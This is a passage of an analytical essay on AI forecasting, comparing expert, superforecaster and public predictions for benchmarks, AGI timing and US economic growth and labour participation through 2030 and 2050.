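Other forecasters gave earlier dates, though few expected 2026. In a 2025 panel of experts described by Sarma and colleagues, a quarter put the chance of AI solving a Millennium problem by 2040 at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less. If the chance is the same each year until it happens, the researchers' median of 2054 implies about 30% by 2040, which would place them at the edge of the panel's most sceptical quarter. Todd, who was more optimistic about AI than most forecasters, gave only a 7% chance by December 2027.

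A stricter question on Metaculus, *when will ai solve a millennium problem* (2024), required the AI to operate independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. The median forecast was December 2035, with about a 26% chance of a solution before 2030. Only 17 people had answered, and some may have answered long after the researchers did. The solution to Navier–Stokes may not meet the requirement that the AI operate independently. The European Mathematical Society notes in its *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) that OpenAI's paper acknowledges the work of mathematicians alongside the AI models.

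## The expert panel asked about 2026, 2030 and 2040

The experts who disagreed widely about a Millennium problem belong to the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's design and first three surveys. The same people answer a new set of questions roughly every month, and the institute plans to continue for at least three years. Each question has rules for deciding the outcome, and panellists can win prizes for accuracy. Researchers can therefore score a panellist's forecasts for near dates while the same person's forecasts for later dates are still open.

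A total of 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The institute chose people policymakers would be likely to consult, such as highly cited researchers and staff at the largest AI companies. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public answer the same questions. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, and the median superforecaster spent 90.

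The experts who answered differed somewhat from those invited. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many worry about AI, made up 14% of the invited experts and 28% of those who answered. Staff of leading AI labs made up 18% of the invited experts and 8% of those who answered. Weighting the answers to correct for these differences hardly changed the results. The four professions gave similar forecasts. Of 408 comparisons between pairs of professions, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, not far above what chance would produce.

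### Which pairs are compressed

Many of the questions cover two or three dates. The table shows the experts' median answers to five questions that included 2040. The two questions about companies come from the panel's fourth survey, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

| Question | When asked | 2030 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
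| AI's share of US electricity use | 1% | 7% | 12% |
| Adults who use AI for companionship every day | 6% | 15% | 30% |
| Value of top AI companies per employee | $14.2 million | $20 million | $32 million |
| Share of new hires at 15 top technology companies with up to a year's experience | 7% | About 7% | 7.8% |
| Chance that AI has solved a Millennium problem or substantially helped to | – | 20% | 60% |

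The constant-hazard yardstick applies directly only to the last row, because the other rows don't give cumulative probabilities. The median expert also gave a 10% chance by the end of 2027. With a constant hazard, that would imply about 21% by 2030 and 49% by 2040, so these answers are not compressed.

A similar check works for the companionship answers. If the same fraction of the remaining non-users takes up the habit each year and nobody gives it up, 15% in 2030 becomes 30% in 2040, which is exactly the median expert's answer. The 2040 answer therefore reflects the extra ten years, whether or not anyone did this calculation.

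The panel's electricity forecasts imply that growth will slow sharply after 2030. Rising from 1% to 7% of the country's electricity by 2030 means growth of about 40% a year, while rising from 7% to 12% over the next ten years means about 5.5% a year. Some slowdown is unavoidable, because growth of 40% a year would use up all the country's electricity before 2040. Experts with low forecasts mentioned permits, chips, cooling water and transmission lines. But these mostly cause delays, which matter less for 2040 because companies will have had fifteen years to build.

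The hiring forecasts change the least between dates. The share of new hires with little experience was 15% in both 2019 and 2023, then fell to 7%, and the median expert expects it to stay close to that until 2040. Some panellists thought that companies would use contractors and AI in place of junior staff. That explains why the share would be low, but not why it would stay steady, since AI will presumably improve. The median may also be flat because some panellists expect a rise and others expect a fall. Still, an answer so close to the current figure suggests that many panellists just repeated it.

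On new drugs, the public's answers rise much less between 2027 and 2040 than the experts' do. The median member of the public expected AI-discovered drugs to make up 2.5% of sales of recently approved drugs in 2027 and 15% in 2040, a sixfold increase. The median expert said 1.6% and 25%, about a sixteenfold increase. One expert explained the low 2027 figure by noting that approval typically takes over ten years and that no AI-discovered drug seemed to have begun the last phase of trials. These facts are a reason to answer low for 2027 and much higher for 2040, but people who don't know them may start from a general impression of AI in medicine and adjust it only a little for the date.

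The experts also estimated when three companies with five or fewer employees would each report a value of at least $10 billion. The median expert gave a 5% chance by the end of 2027 and 50% by the end of 2032. If the hazard were constant, a 5% chance by the first date would imply only about 16% by the second. Like the AI researchers asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), these experts seem to expect the hazard to rise.

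The panel was also less certain about later dates. Murphy and colleagues combined the experts' individual ranges into one distribution for the share of work hours in which people use generative AI. Its standard deviation was 5.7 percentage points for 2025, 13 for 2027 and 22 for 2030. Disagreement between experts accounted for 35% of the variation for 2025 and 47% for 2030. The experts therefore gave wider ranges for later dates, but the differences between their central estimates grew even faster.

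### Answers for 2030 that were out of date in 2025

The fourth survey ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025 and included a question about LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of programming ability. The median expert expected the best AI model to solve 14% of the problems in its "hard" group in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, reaching the 2030 figure five years early. Todd, who had joined the panel in August, puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%.

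The score moves in large steps because the test has few problems. A reader commented under the institute's post that the set in use had only 15 hard problems, and that the best four models had each solved one when the panel answered. Each problem adds almost seven points, so the median forecast for 2026 amounted to solving two problems, and the forecast for 2030 to solving five. The reader also noted that the four models had solved three different problems between them, so GPT-5.2's five included only two that no model had solved before.

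Models took longer to overtake the forecasts for FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems. In the summer of 2025 the best score was 19%, and the median expert expected 75% by the end of 2030. According to Todd, models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

Todd, whose own forecasts for both tests were higher than most but still far too low, blames part of the error on the percentage scale. If a score doubles at regular intervals, it goes from 2% to 4%, then 8%, 16% and 32%. The first doubling adds two points and the last adds sixteen, although each takes the same time. Someone who sees the score rise from 2% to 4% and expects it to keep gaining two points per interval will soon forecast far too low.

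A score can't double once it passes 50%, so a better measure of progress across the full range is the odds, the number of problems solved for each one failed. If the odds grow by the same factor every year, the score follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at both ends and quickly in the middle. One FrontierMath forecaster on the panel said benchmark scores roughly follow this shape.

Measured by odds, the two LiveCodeBench answers imply quite different rates of progress. One problem in fifteen gives odds of 1 to 14, and a score of 14% gives odds of about 1 to 6, so the experts expected the odds to rise about 2.3-fold in the first year. At that pace, the score would reach about 80% in 2030. Their answer of 33% implies that the odds would rise only about 1.3-fold a year after 2026. In percentage points, the same forecast looks quite steady, with a rise of about seven points in the first year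 and five a year after that. The experts may have expected a real slowdown, but it is at least as likely that they didn't notice they were forecasting one.

### The survey of spring 2026

The eighth survey ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes two questions about the METR time horizon, measured at 80% success. When the survey opened, the longest time horizon was an hour and a half. Panellists forecast what the longest would be by the end of 2026, and the year in which a model would reach eight hours.

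The answers for the near dates imply how fast the horizon is doubling, so we can calculate when it would reach eight hours if it kept growing at that rate.

| | Median forecast for the end of 2026 | Eight hours at the same pace | Median answer for eight hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | September 2027 | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | September 2027 | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | December 2027 | 2037 |

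All three groups expected the horizon to double about every seven or eight months until the end of 2026. If it kept doubling at the rate each group expected, it would reach eight hours shortly before the date the superforecasters gave, more than two years before the experts' date, and about nine years before the public's. The order resembles that in the Assad experiment, in which the superforecasters adjusted for the length of the period and the ordinary forecasters barely did. A slowdown was possible, but to justify its date, the public would have had to expect growth to drop to about one doubling every seven years.

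On 8 May, less than three weeks after the near-term forecasts, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. That was already above the public's median forecast for the end of the year and close to the other two medians.

The same survey asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as a commercial system that outperforms all but the best tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must do this on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. Panellists first estimated the chance that more than half the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. They then gave the year they expected this to happen, if it does.

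The median expert put the chance at 80%. Assuming it happens, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters also said 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The experts' answers imply that AGI becomes as likely as not in the late 2050s. The panel's 2050 date is easy to misquote as that point, but it leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees this century. Multiplying the two sets of answers gives roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050, 60% by 2065 and 80% by 2100, although medians of separate questions don't combine exactly. A constant hazard that gave 20% by 2039 would give 33% by 2050, 48% by 2065 and 70% by 2100. The experts' long-range answers about AGI are therefore more spread out than the yardstick, although their answers about coding tests a few years ahead were too close together.

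### Votes reported as probabilities

The AGI question depends on what the panel will say, because no one else can settle whether AGI exists. For a similar question in the first survey, experts read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. They then estimated what percentage of panellists would say, at the end of 2030, that each description best matched what had happened. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow. In the first version of their paper, Murphy and colleagues mistakenly reported these as the experts' probabilities of rapid and slow progress.

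Critics pointed out in November 2025 that a share of votes is not a probability. A panellist who is certain that progress will not be rapid, but expects a quarter of the panel to vote for "rapid" regardless, should answer 25%. Another panellist might give rapid progress a 20% chance, and expect 80% of the panel to vote for it if it happens and 10% if it doesn't. That panellist should answer 24%, the average expected share, which is almost the same answer even though the two disagree about how likely rapid progress is.

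The best answer also depends on how the institute awards the prizes. If it penalises squared error, the second panellist should give the average, 24%. If it penalises absolute error, they should give the most likely share of votes, 10%. Few people would work this out during a survey, and many probably gave their own probability of rapid progress, which the question did not ask for.

The institute asked about votes so that the forecasts could be scored. People may still disagree in 2030 about which description came closest, but anyone can count votes. The institute accepted the criticism of its wording and corrected the paper, which now states that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose rapid progress. That figure still doesn't measure how likely the experts think rapid progress is. The same doubt applies to one of the paper's more surprising results, that the public's average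 for rapid progress, 26%, was higher than the experts'. On most other questions the public expected less progress than the experts did.

The AGI question avoids the worst of this by asking for the probability that a majority will agree. Its answers still combine the arrival of AGI with the panel's willingness to recognise it, which may come years later.

### Too slow, about right or too optimistic

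In October 2026 Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with events and concluded that almost everyone had underestimated progress. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rough rule was that what the leaders predicted would happen in six months took six to eighteen months.

Some revenue forecasts were also too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies reached $100 billion by July. Even the aggressive scenario in *AI 2027* gave the largest AI company an annualised revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies combined may be too high. Most forecasters were right that AI would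 not yet have large effects on employment or the wider economy.

Two of Todd's five formal forecasts fell outside the range given for them, both because they predicted much slower progress than occurred. In early 2025 no one knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and Todd often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. That was a reasonable hedge, but the faster trend continued.

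Some of the errors came from the starting figure that forecasters saw. Todd reports that most people expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%. The panel's question gave a baseline of 2% for late 2024. A later version of the study behind that baseline gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. Someone who expected AI use to double would have answered 4% from the old baseline and about 8% from the new midpoint.

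A different group forecast benchmark scores much more accurately. Around the start of 2025, the newsletter AI Digest asked 421 people to make predictions for the end of that year, and the research group Epoch AI reviewed the results.

| Question | Value when asked | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is the level of human experts) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
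| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55%, or 72% after a new OpenAI model | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 2%, or 24% after the new model | 40% | 41% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or advancing technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

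Of the median forecasts for the five benchmarks, two were almost exactly right, one was a little too high, and two were too low. The revenue forecast was too low by almost half. An outdated starting figure explains part of that error, as it did for AI use at work. Epoch AI estimates that revenue was already about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. But even tripling that, as the more bullish forecasters expected, gives only $19.2 billion.

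These forecasters had mostly found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter and social media posts, and half of them expected HLMI by 2030. They were far more bullish than LEAP's experts. On FrontierMath, they expected 40% for the end of 2025, while Todd expected 32% for the end of 2026, which was high for the panel. LEAP's experts were also far too low on LiveCodeBench for a date about a year away, so the one-year range doesn't explain why AI Digest's forecasters did well. They already believed in fast progress and happened to be right about benchmarks in 2025.

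The LessWrong user jessicata reached nearly the opposite conclusion to Todd's. In a yearly review of AI predictions, jessicata graded eleven about 2025 and found that eight were too optimistic. Elon Musk had said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by then. Someone else expected a score of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, but the best model reached about 37%. Another prediction was that an AI agent would replace half of all white-collar jobs within six months.

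The review attributes its result to selection, since people who expect an ordinary year seldom announce it. The same kind of selection affects published dates for human-level AI. LEAP and AI Digest avoid some of this selection by recording every answer, including unremarkable ones. The eleven predictions are evidence about public statements, but provide little evidence of what most experts or forecasters privately expected.

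The Forecasting Research Institute has also scored the first results of its long-range tournament, which collected forecasts from 169 experts and superforecasters in 2022. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* summarises the outcomes of the 38 questions, out of 172, that had been resolved by 2025. The table shows the probabilities that forecasters gave to what happened on four questions about AI.

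| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They expected machines to capture at least 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but they captured 0.01 million. The forecasters underestimated progress in software but overestimated it for equipment that companies have to build and install, so they were not cautious about technology in general.

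A similar split appeared in an earlier Metaculus tournament on AI. According to an analysis published by Open Philanthropy, forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and the number of research papers, and to a lesser extent economic measures. AI Digest's forecasters also overestimated public concern. The revenue forecasts are an exception because they were much too low, even though revenue depends on customers as well as software.

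The reviews disagree mostly because they chose different forecasts. Todd and the institute looked largely at benchmarks, where progress was fast, and at people who gave numbers when asked. The LessWrong review looked at bold public claims, many about machines replacing or surpassing people altogether. AI Digest asked enthusiasts about a single year.

A forecast for 2030 can prove too slow as early as 2026, as the LiveCodeBench one did, but it can't prove too fast until 2030. Any review that includes forecasts before they are due will therefore find more that were too slow, just as Japan's evaluators found topics that had arrived early while others were still pending. Even allowing for this, the panel's benchmark forecasts were too low by wide margins, but nobody can yet say whether the boldest forecasts for 2030 were more accurate.

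### Whether to move the far date

Suppose someone expects AGI in 2050, and a milestone arrives seven months before they expected it. If they have learned only that one step came early, their AGI date should move about seven months earlier. If they have learned that AI is advancing twice as fast as they thought, the remaining 24 years become 12 and the date moves to 2038. If they think that coding tests have little to do with AGI, the date should hardly move.

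One early result can't show which of these is right, but many early results across coding, mathematics and revenue favour the second over the first. They are weaker evidence against the third. Epoch AI notes that Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is decades away, disagrees with Eli Lifland mainly about how much benchmarks reveal, rather than how fast scores will rise. Fast progress on benchmarks alone won't settle that disagreement. In AI Digest's survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast 2025 about as accurately as people who expected them later.

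The same evidence can move near and far dates in opposite directions. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) considers when AI will fully automate AI research. Steady growth in the METR time horizon during 2025 made the trend more trustworthy, which is a reason to raise the chance of automation by 2033. But automation before 2028 would probably require unusually fast progress, which had not occurred that year, so that chance had to fall. The post concludes that the downward effect is stronger overall. Updating the two dates differently requires reasoning about each one separately, rather than relying on a single general feeling about AI.

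So far, good short-range forecasters also offer little guidance about the distant future. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between people's accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of long-term risks. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. The median forecast did better than most individuals but showed no sign of beating the trend rule. More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

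LEAP has asked one long-range question twice, so we can compare its members' answers before and after nine months of mostly early results. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, panellists estimated how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040. Each person divided 100% among the levels of a scale devised by the writer Nate Silver, on which credit cards are a 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity is an 8 ("of the century"), agriculture is a 9 ("of the millennium") and the rise of humans is a 10.

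| Average expected level for 2040 | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The superforecasters started well below the experts and moved the most. Their most common top choice went from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century". The share of experts whose top choice was "technology of the century" also rose, from 38% to 53%. The Forecasting Research Institute could match 264 experts and superforecasters across the two surveys. About three-quarters of them stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% went up by more than one level and 11% went down by more than one.

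One level on the scale separates credit cards from electricity, so an average rise of 0.2 may be a sensible response to nine months of news when the forecast is for a date fourteen years away. But the 11% who lowered their forecasts by more than a level did so while benchmark scores were exceeding most predictions. Some may have decided that better scores were having little effect on ordinary life. Others may have forgotten their first answer and made up a new one, in which case part of the movement in both directions is noise.

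## Economists who gave the same growth rate for 2030 and 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy research, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the US public. The economists forecast yearly growth of 2.5% for both 2030 and 2050.

The economists spent eight hours on the survey on average, and the institute paid them $100 an hour for up to ten hours. Nearly all of them worked on the economics of AI (24) or on growth and technology more broadly (43). Senior and North American economists were less likely to take part, so the institute gave their answers extra weight, which made little difference.

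### What the survey asked

"2030" and "2050" refer to the five-year periods ending at the beginning of those years. Respondents forecast average yearly growth in real US GDP (output adjusted for inflation) for each period. No question covered the fifteen years between the periods, so someone who expects AI to cause a boom that starts and ends within those years could give 2.5% for both periods.

For each period, respondents gave a central growth forecast, a low figure that growth had a 10% chance of falling below, and a high figure that it had a 10% chance of exceeding.

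| Economists' answers | 2025–2030 | 2045–2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Median low figure | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| Median central forecast | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Middle half of the central forecasts | 2.0–3.0% | 2.0–3.0% |
| Median high figure | 4.0% | 5.0% |

The central forecast stayed the same, but the gap between the low and high figures grew from 3 percentage points to 4.6. The typical economist was therefore less certain about the later period, whereas someone who ignored the date would have given the same range for both.

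The exact match between the two medians is partly luck. With a sample this small, the economists' true median for the later period could plausibly be anywhere from 2.1% to 3.0%. In February 2026 the institute gave a shorter version of the survey to its expert panel, which included 54 economists. Their medians were 2.5% for the earlier period and 3.0% for the later one. The flat median may also hide rises and falls that cancel out, as with the panel's hiring forecasts.

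### Equal rates and unequal outcomes

Small differences in the growth rate add up over twenty years.

| Yearly growth | Increase over twenty years | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | 40% | 41 years |
| 2.5% | 64% | 28 years |
| 3.5% | 99% | 20 years |
| 5.3% | 181% | 13 years |

How much of the 2.5% comes from AI depends on how fast the economy would grow without it. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, government agencies and private forecasters typically expect growth of 2.0% in the medium run and 1.7% in the long run. The economists' forecast is 0.5 percentage points above the first and 0.8 above the second. The gap is wider still for the two official projections the institute lists for the late 2040s, 1.3% and 1.6%. By this measure, although the economists gave the same rate for both years, they expect growth to exceed the usual forecasts by more in 2050 than in 2030.

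The economists' other answers suggest a different baseline. Like the institute's panel, they read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030. In the slow version, AI can do only half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. Assuming slow progress, the median economist forecast growth of 2.0% for both periods. The overall forecast of 2.5% is half a percentage point higher in both periods, so by this measure the gap doesn't widen.

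The economists may not share the official view that growth will slow, or they may think that AI will catch up after a slow start and offset the slowdown. The scenarios specified only what AI could do by 2030, so respondents could make their own assumptions about the next twenty years. One economist expected AI to be equally capable by 2050 in all three scenarios.

### Growth after rapid AI progress

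The Forecasting Research Institute asked for growth forecasts that assumed the rapid scenario had happened. In that scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030 and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do now. It can finish years of research in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

| Median forecast | 2030, overall | 2050, overall | 2030, rapid progress | 2050, rapid progress |
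|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

Even assuming rapid progress, the economists' growth forecast for 2050 is only 0.2 percentage points above their forecast for 2030, while the AI experts' forecast rises by 1.6 points. The most cautious members of both groups gave similar answers for 2050, with the lowest quarter of economists at 3.0% or less and the lowest quarter of AI experts at 3.1% or less. But the highest quarter of economists gave 4.5% or more, and the highest quarter of AI experts gave 10% or more, up from 6% or more for 2030. Much of the difference between the groups therefore comes from AI experts who expect growth to keep accelerating. Only 47 AI experts answered, so their 5.3% median is imprecise, and the true median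 could plausibly be between 3.5% and 7.0%.

The two groups' answers fit different ideas about what AI does to an economy. AI might produce a one-time increase in output. For example, if AI lets the same workforce produce 20% more, and firms take twenty years to adopt it, growth will be about 0.9 percentage points higher during those years and then return to its old rate. Better AI would make the increase larger, but growth would still fall back once firms had finished adopting it.

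If AI also does research, growth may not fall back. Higher output pays for more computers, which run more AI researchers, whose ideas raise output again. The institute cites a review by economists Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek of models in which this feedback speeds up growth. It also cites Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who estimate that AI will add 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points to yearly productivity growth, but probably only temporarily unless it automates the production of ideas.

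The economists agreed that AI could add most to growth through research, but some doubted that any developed economy could sustain growth of 10% or more, which none has done. They also pointed out that power stations, data centres and robot factories take years to build, and that people will remain a bottleneck in some kinds of work.

### Why AI progress explains only 5% of the variance

Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) calls the survey's results the best set of estimates available. It also quotes a roughly correct figure, that only 5.2% of the variance in the forecasts is between scenarios, but the quoted passage wrongly attributes this part to disagreement about AI capabilities. The institute's breakdown for economists divides the variance into four parts.

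| Source of variance in growth forecasts | 2030 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The last two rows make up the 5%. Nearly all of it comes from individual economists' uncertainty about how fast AI will progress, and only 0.3% comes from disagreement among them.

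The share is small because the economists gave rapid progress only a 14% chance and expected it to add about one point to growth. The variance from that event is 0.14 × 0.86 × 1², or about 0.12. The forecasts for 2030 have a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, so their total variance is about 2.2. Dividing 0.12 by 2.2 gives a share of roughly 5%.

Knowing whether AI will progress rapidly by 2030 would therefore leave the economists almost as unsure about growth as before, and their flat forecast doesn't depend much on doubts about AI. The economists on the institute's panel gave rapid progress a median chance of 20%, twice the median in the main survey, but both groups forecast the same growth for 2030.

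The breakdown is less convincing as evidence that economists disagree about the economy rather than AI. It combines slow and moderate progress into one scenario, so disagreement about which is more likely counts as disagreement about the economy. A quarter of the economists gave slow progress a chance of 17% or less, and another quarter gave it 60% or more. The breakdown also counts disagreement about what AI will do after 2030 as disagreement about the economy, which matters especially for the 2050 forecasts.

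### What the economists wrote

The economists most often explained modest growth by saying that technologies spread slowly, which by itself suggests a higher figure for 2050 than for 2030. One economist noted that the typical manufacturer took fifty years to switch to electricity, but expected AI to spread faster and forecast high growth for 2050 in every scenario.

Slow diffusion can explain equal growth forecasts for 2030 and 2050 only if the gains have also run out by 2045. Another economist made roughly this argument. Earlier technologies took two to four decades to raise productivity, but AI should be quicker because most firms can rent it over the internet instead of building their own equipment, so most of its effect would be over by 2050. Growth could then be ordinary in both periods, with the boom falling in the years the survey left out.

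If that boom raised growth to 4% from 2030 to 2045, and growth were 2.5% before and after, the economy in 2050 would be 24% larger than with 2.5% throughout. The institute's projections for 2050 would leave out this gain, because the institute assumes that growth moves in a straight line from the first rate to the second.

Economists also mentioned an ageing population, lower immigration, trade wars and climate change. These could keep GDP growth steady if they get worse as AI's contribution increases. The economists' productivity forecasts suggest that many expected this kind of offset. The median forecast for growth in output per hour was 2.0% a year for 2030 and 2.5% for 2050. GDP growth is roughly growth in output per hour plus growth in hours worked, so if GDP growth stays at 2.5%, growth in hours worked must fall from about 0.5% a year to zero.

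The sum is rough, because the productivity question covered only part of the economy and the medians of separate questions don't necessarily add up. Still, if people had simply copied their first answer, they would probably have done the same for productivity.

The superforecasters seem to have reached the same two growth figures through different reasoning. Their median forecast for productivity growth was 2.2% for 2030 and 2.1% for 2050, so they did not expect a later productivity gain that ageing would offset. They were the only group whose main reason was the historical trend. All respondents saw a chart of past growth, which had averaged 2.4% over the previous five years, and the institute acknowledges that respondents may have relied on the chart too much.

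Some respondents didn't know what to expect. One superforecaster called 2050 "a long way away" and moved the low and high figures further apart. That is a sensible way to express ignorance, but the central forecast then looks the same as a carefully worked-out one. An economist who saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2050 entered −100% as the low figure and 20% growth as the best case. Someone who takes both extremes seriously could still give an unremarkable median.

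The written explanations can't show how many respondents didn't consider 2050 separately. The institute published only the explanations that a language model rated highest for qualities such as clarity and evidence, so careful respondents are overrepresented.

### Fewer people in the labour force

The economists did give different forecasts for 2030 and 2050 on labour force participation, the share of people aged 16 and over who have a job or are looking for one. The rate was 62.6% at the beginning of 2025.

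| Economists' median forecast | 2030 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | 61.5% | 59.2% |
| Overall | 61.0% | 58.3% |
| Rapid AI progress | 59.1% | 55.0% |

The Forecasting Research Institute notes that the Congressional Budget Office expects labor force participation of about 62.2% in 2050. The economists therefore differ from the official forecast on participation much more than one might expect from their flat growth figures. Their uncertainty also grows only on the low side, with their median low figure falling from 57.3% in 2030 to 50.0% in 2050 while their median high figure stays at 65.0%.

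The contrast with growth comes partly from the form of the question. Participation is a level, so people who leave the labour force in 2028 and never return still lower the figure for 2050. If the institute had asked for the size of the economy instead of its growth rate, an economist who expected 2.5% annual growth would have given an answer for 2050 that was 64% higher than the one for 2030.

Converting the participation forecasts into yearly changes has the opposite effect. In the overall forecast, participation falls by about 0.3 points a year until 2030 and by less than half that afterwards. With rapid AI progress, it falls by 0.7 points a year until 2030 and by 0.2 points a year afterwards.

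The difference between the slow and rapid scenarios is a rough measure of how much of the fall the economists attribute to AI. It is 2.4 points in 2030 and 4.2 in 2050, so they expect more than half of the 2050 effect within the first five years. This is hard to reconcile with the argument that AI will take decades to change the economy, because firms that need that long to reorganise around AI should also need a long time to do without workers. One possible answer, which many forecasters gave, is that AI will replace people quickly and new jobs will appear later.

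### Whether the economists are right

One argument for the economists' forecast is that electricity, cars and personal computers changed how people work without permanently raising US growth. The computing boom of the late 1990s added about 0.6 percentage points to yearly productivity growth and then faded. An economy may need a steady supply of new technologies to keep growing at its usual rate, and AI could be the next one. One economist thought growth without much help from AI would be about 2%, because productivity growth had slowed and immigration had fallen. Compared with that baseline, a forecast of 2.5% already includes a substantial effect from AI.

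Their forecasts for AI use also fit steady economic growth. They expected the share of work hours in which people use generative AI to rise from about 3% in late 2024 to 10% in 2030 and 40% in 2050, or roughly 1.4 percentage points a year until 2030 and 1.5 after that. If each extra hour of AI use raises output by the same amount, AI adds about as much to yearly growth in both periods. But AI will presumably be better in the 2040s, so each hour of use should be worth more.

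History is a weaker guide to the rapid scenario, because no earlier technology could do most human work, including research. By 2045, firms would have had fifteen years to adopt AI that could do this. Slow diffusion and construction delays would then be much weaker reasons to expect slow growth, and an ageing population would matter less if machines could do most of the work. Regulation, a preference for human workers, political upheaval or a shortage of something other than labour could still hold growth back. Half of the economists' central forecasts for 2050 are between 3.0% and 4.5%, almost the same range as for 2030. One would expect them to disagree more widely, because nobody knows how strong these obstacles will be.

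The overall forecast of 2.5% is easier to defend. Weighting each scenario's median forecast by the average chance economists gave that scenario produces 2.5% for 2030 and 2.6% for 2050. If the economists had accepted the AI experts' 5.3% for rapid progress, the 2050 figure would have risen only to 2.8%. A much higher overall forecast would require a greater chance of rapid progress or faster growth in the other two scenarios.

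Growth up to 2030 is unlikely to show who is right. The economists' typical low and high figures for that period are 1.0% and 4.0% overall, and 1.2% and 5.5% with rapid progress. Growth of 3% a year would fall within both ranges and would be little help in predicting growth in the late 2040s.
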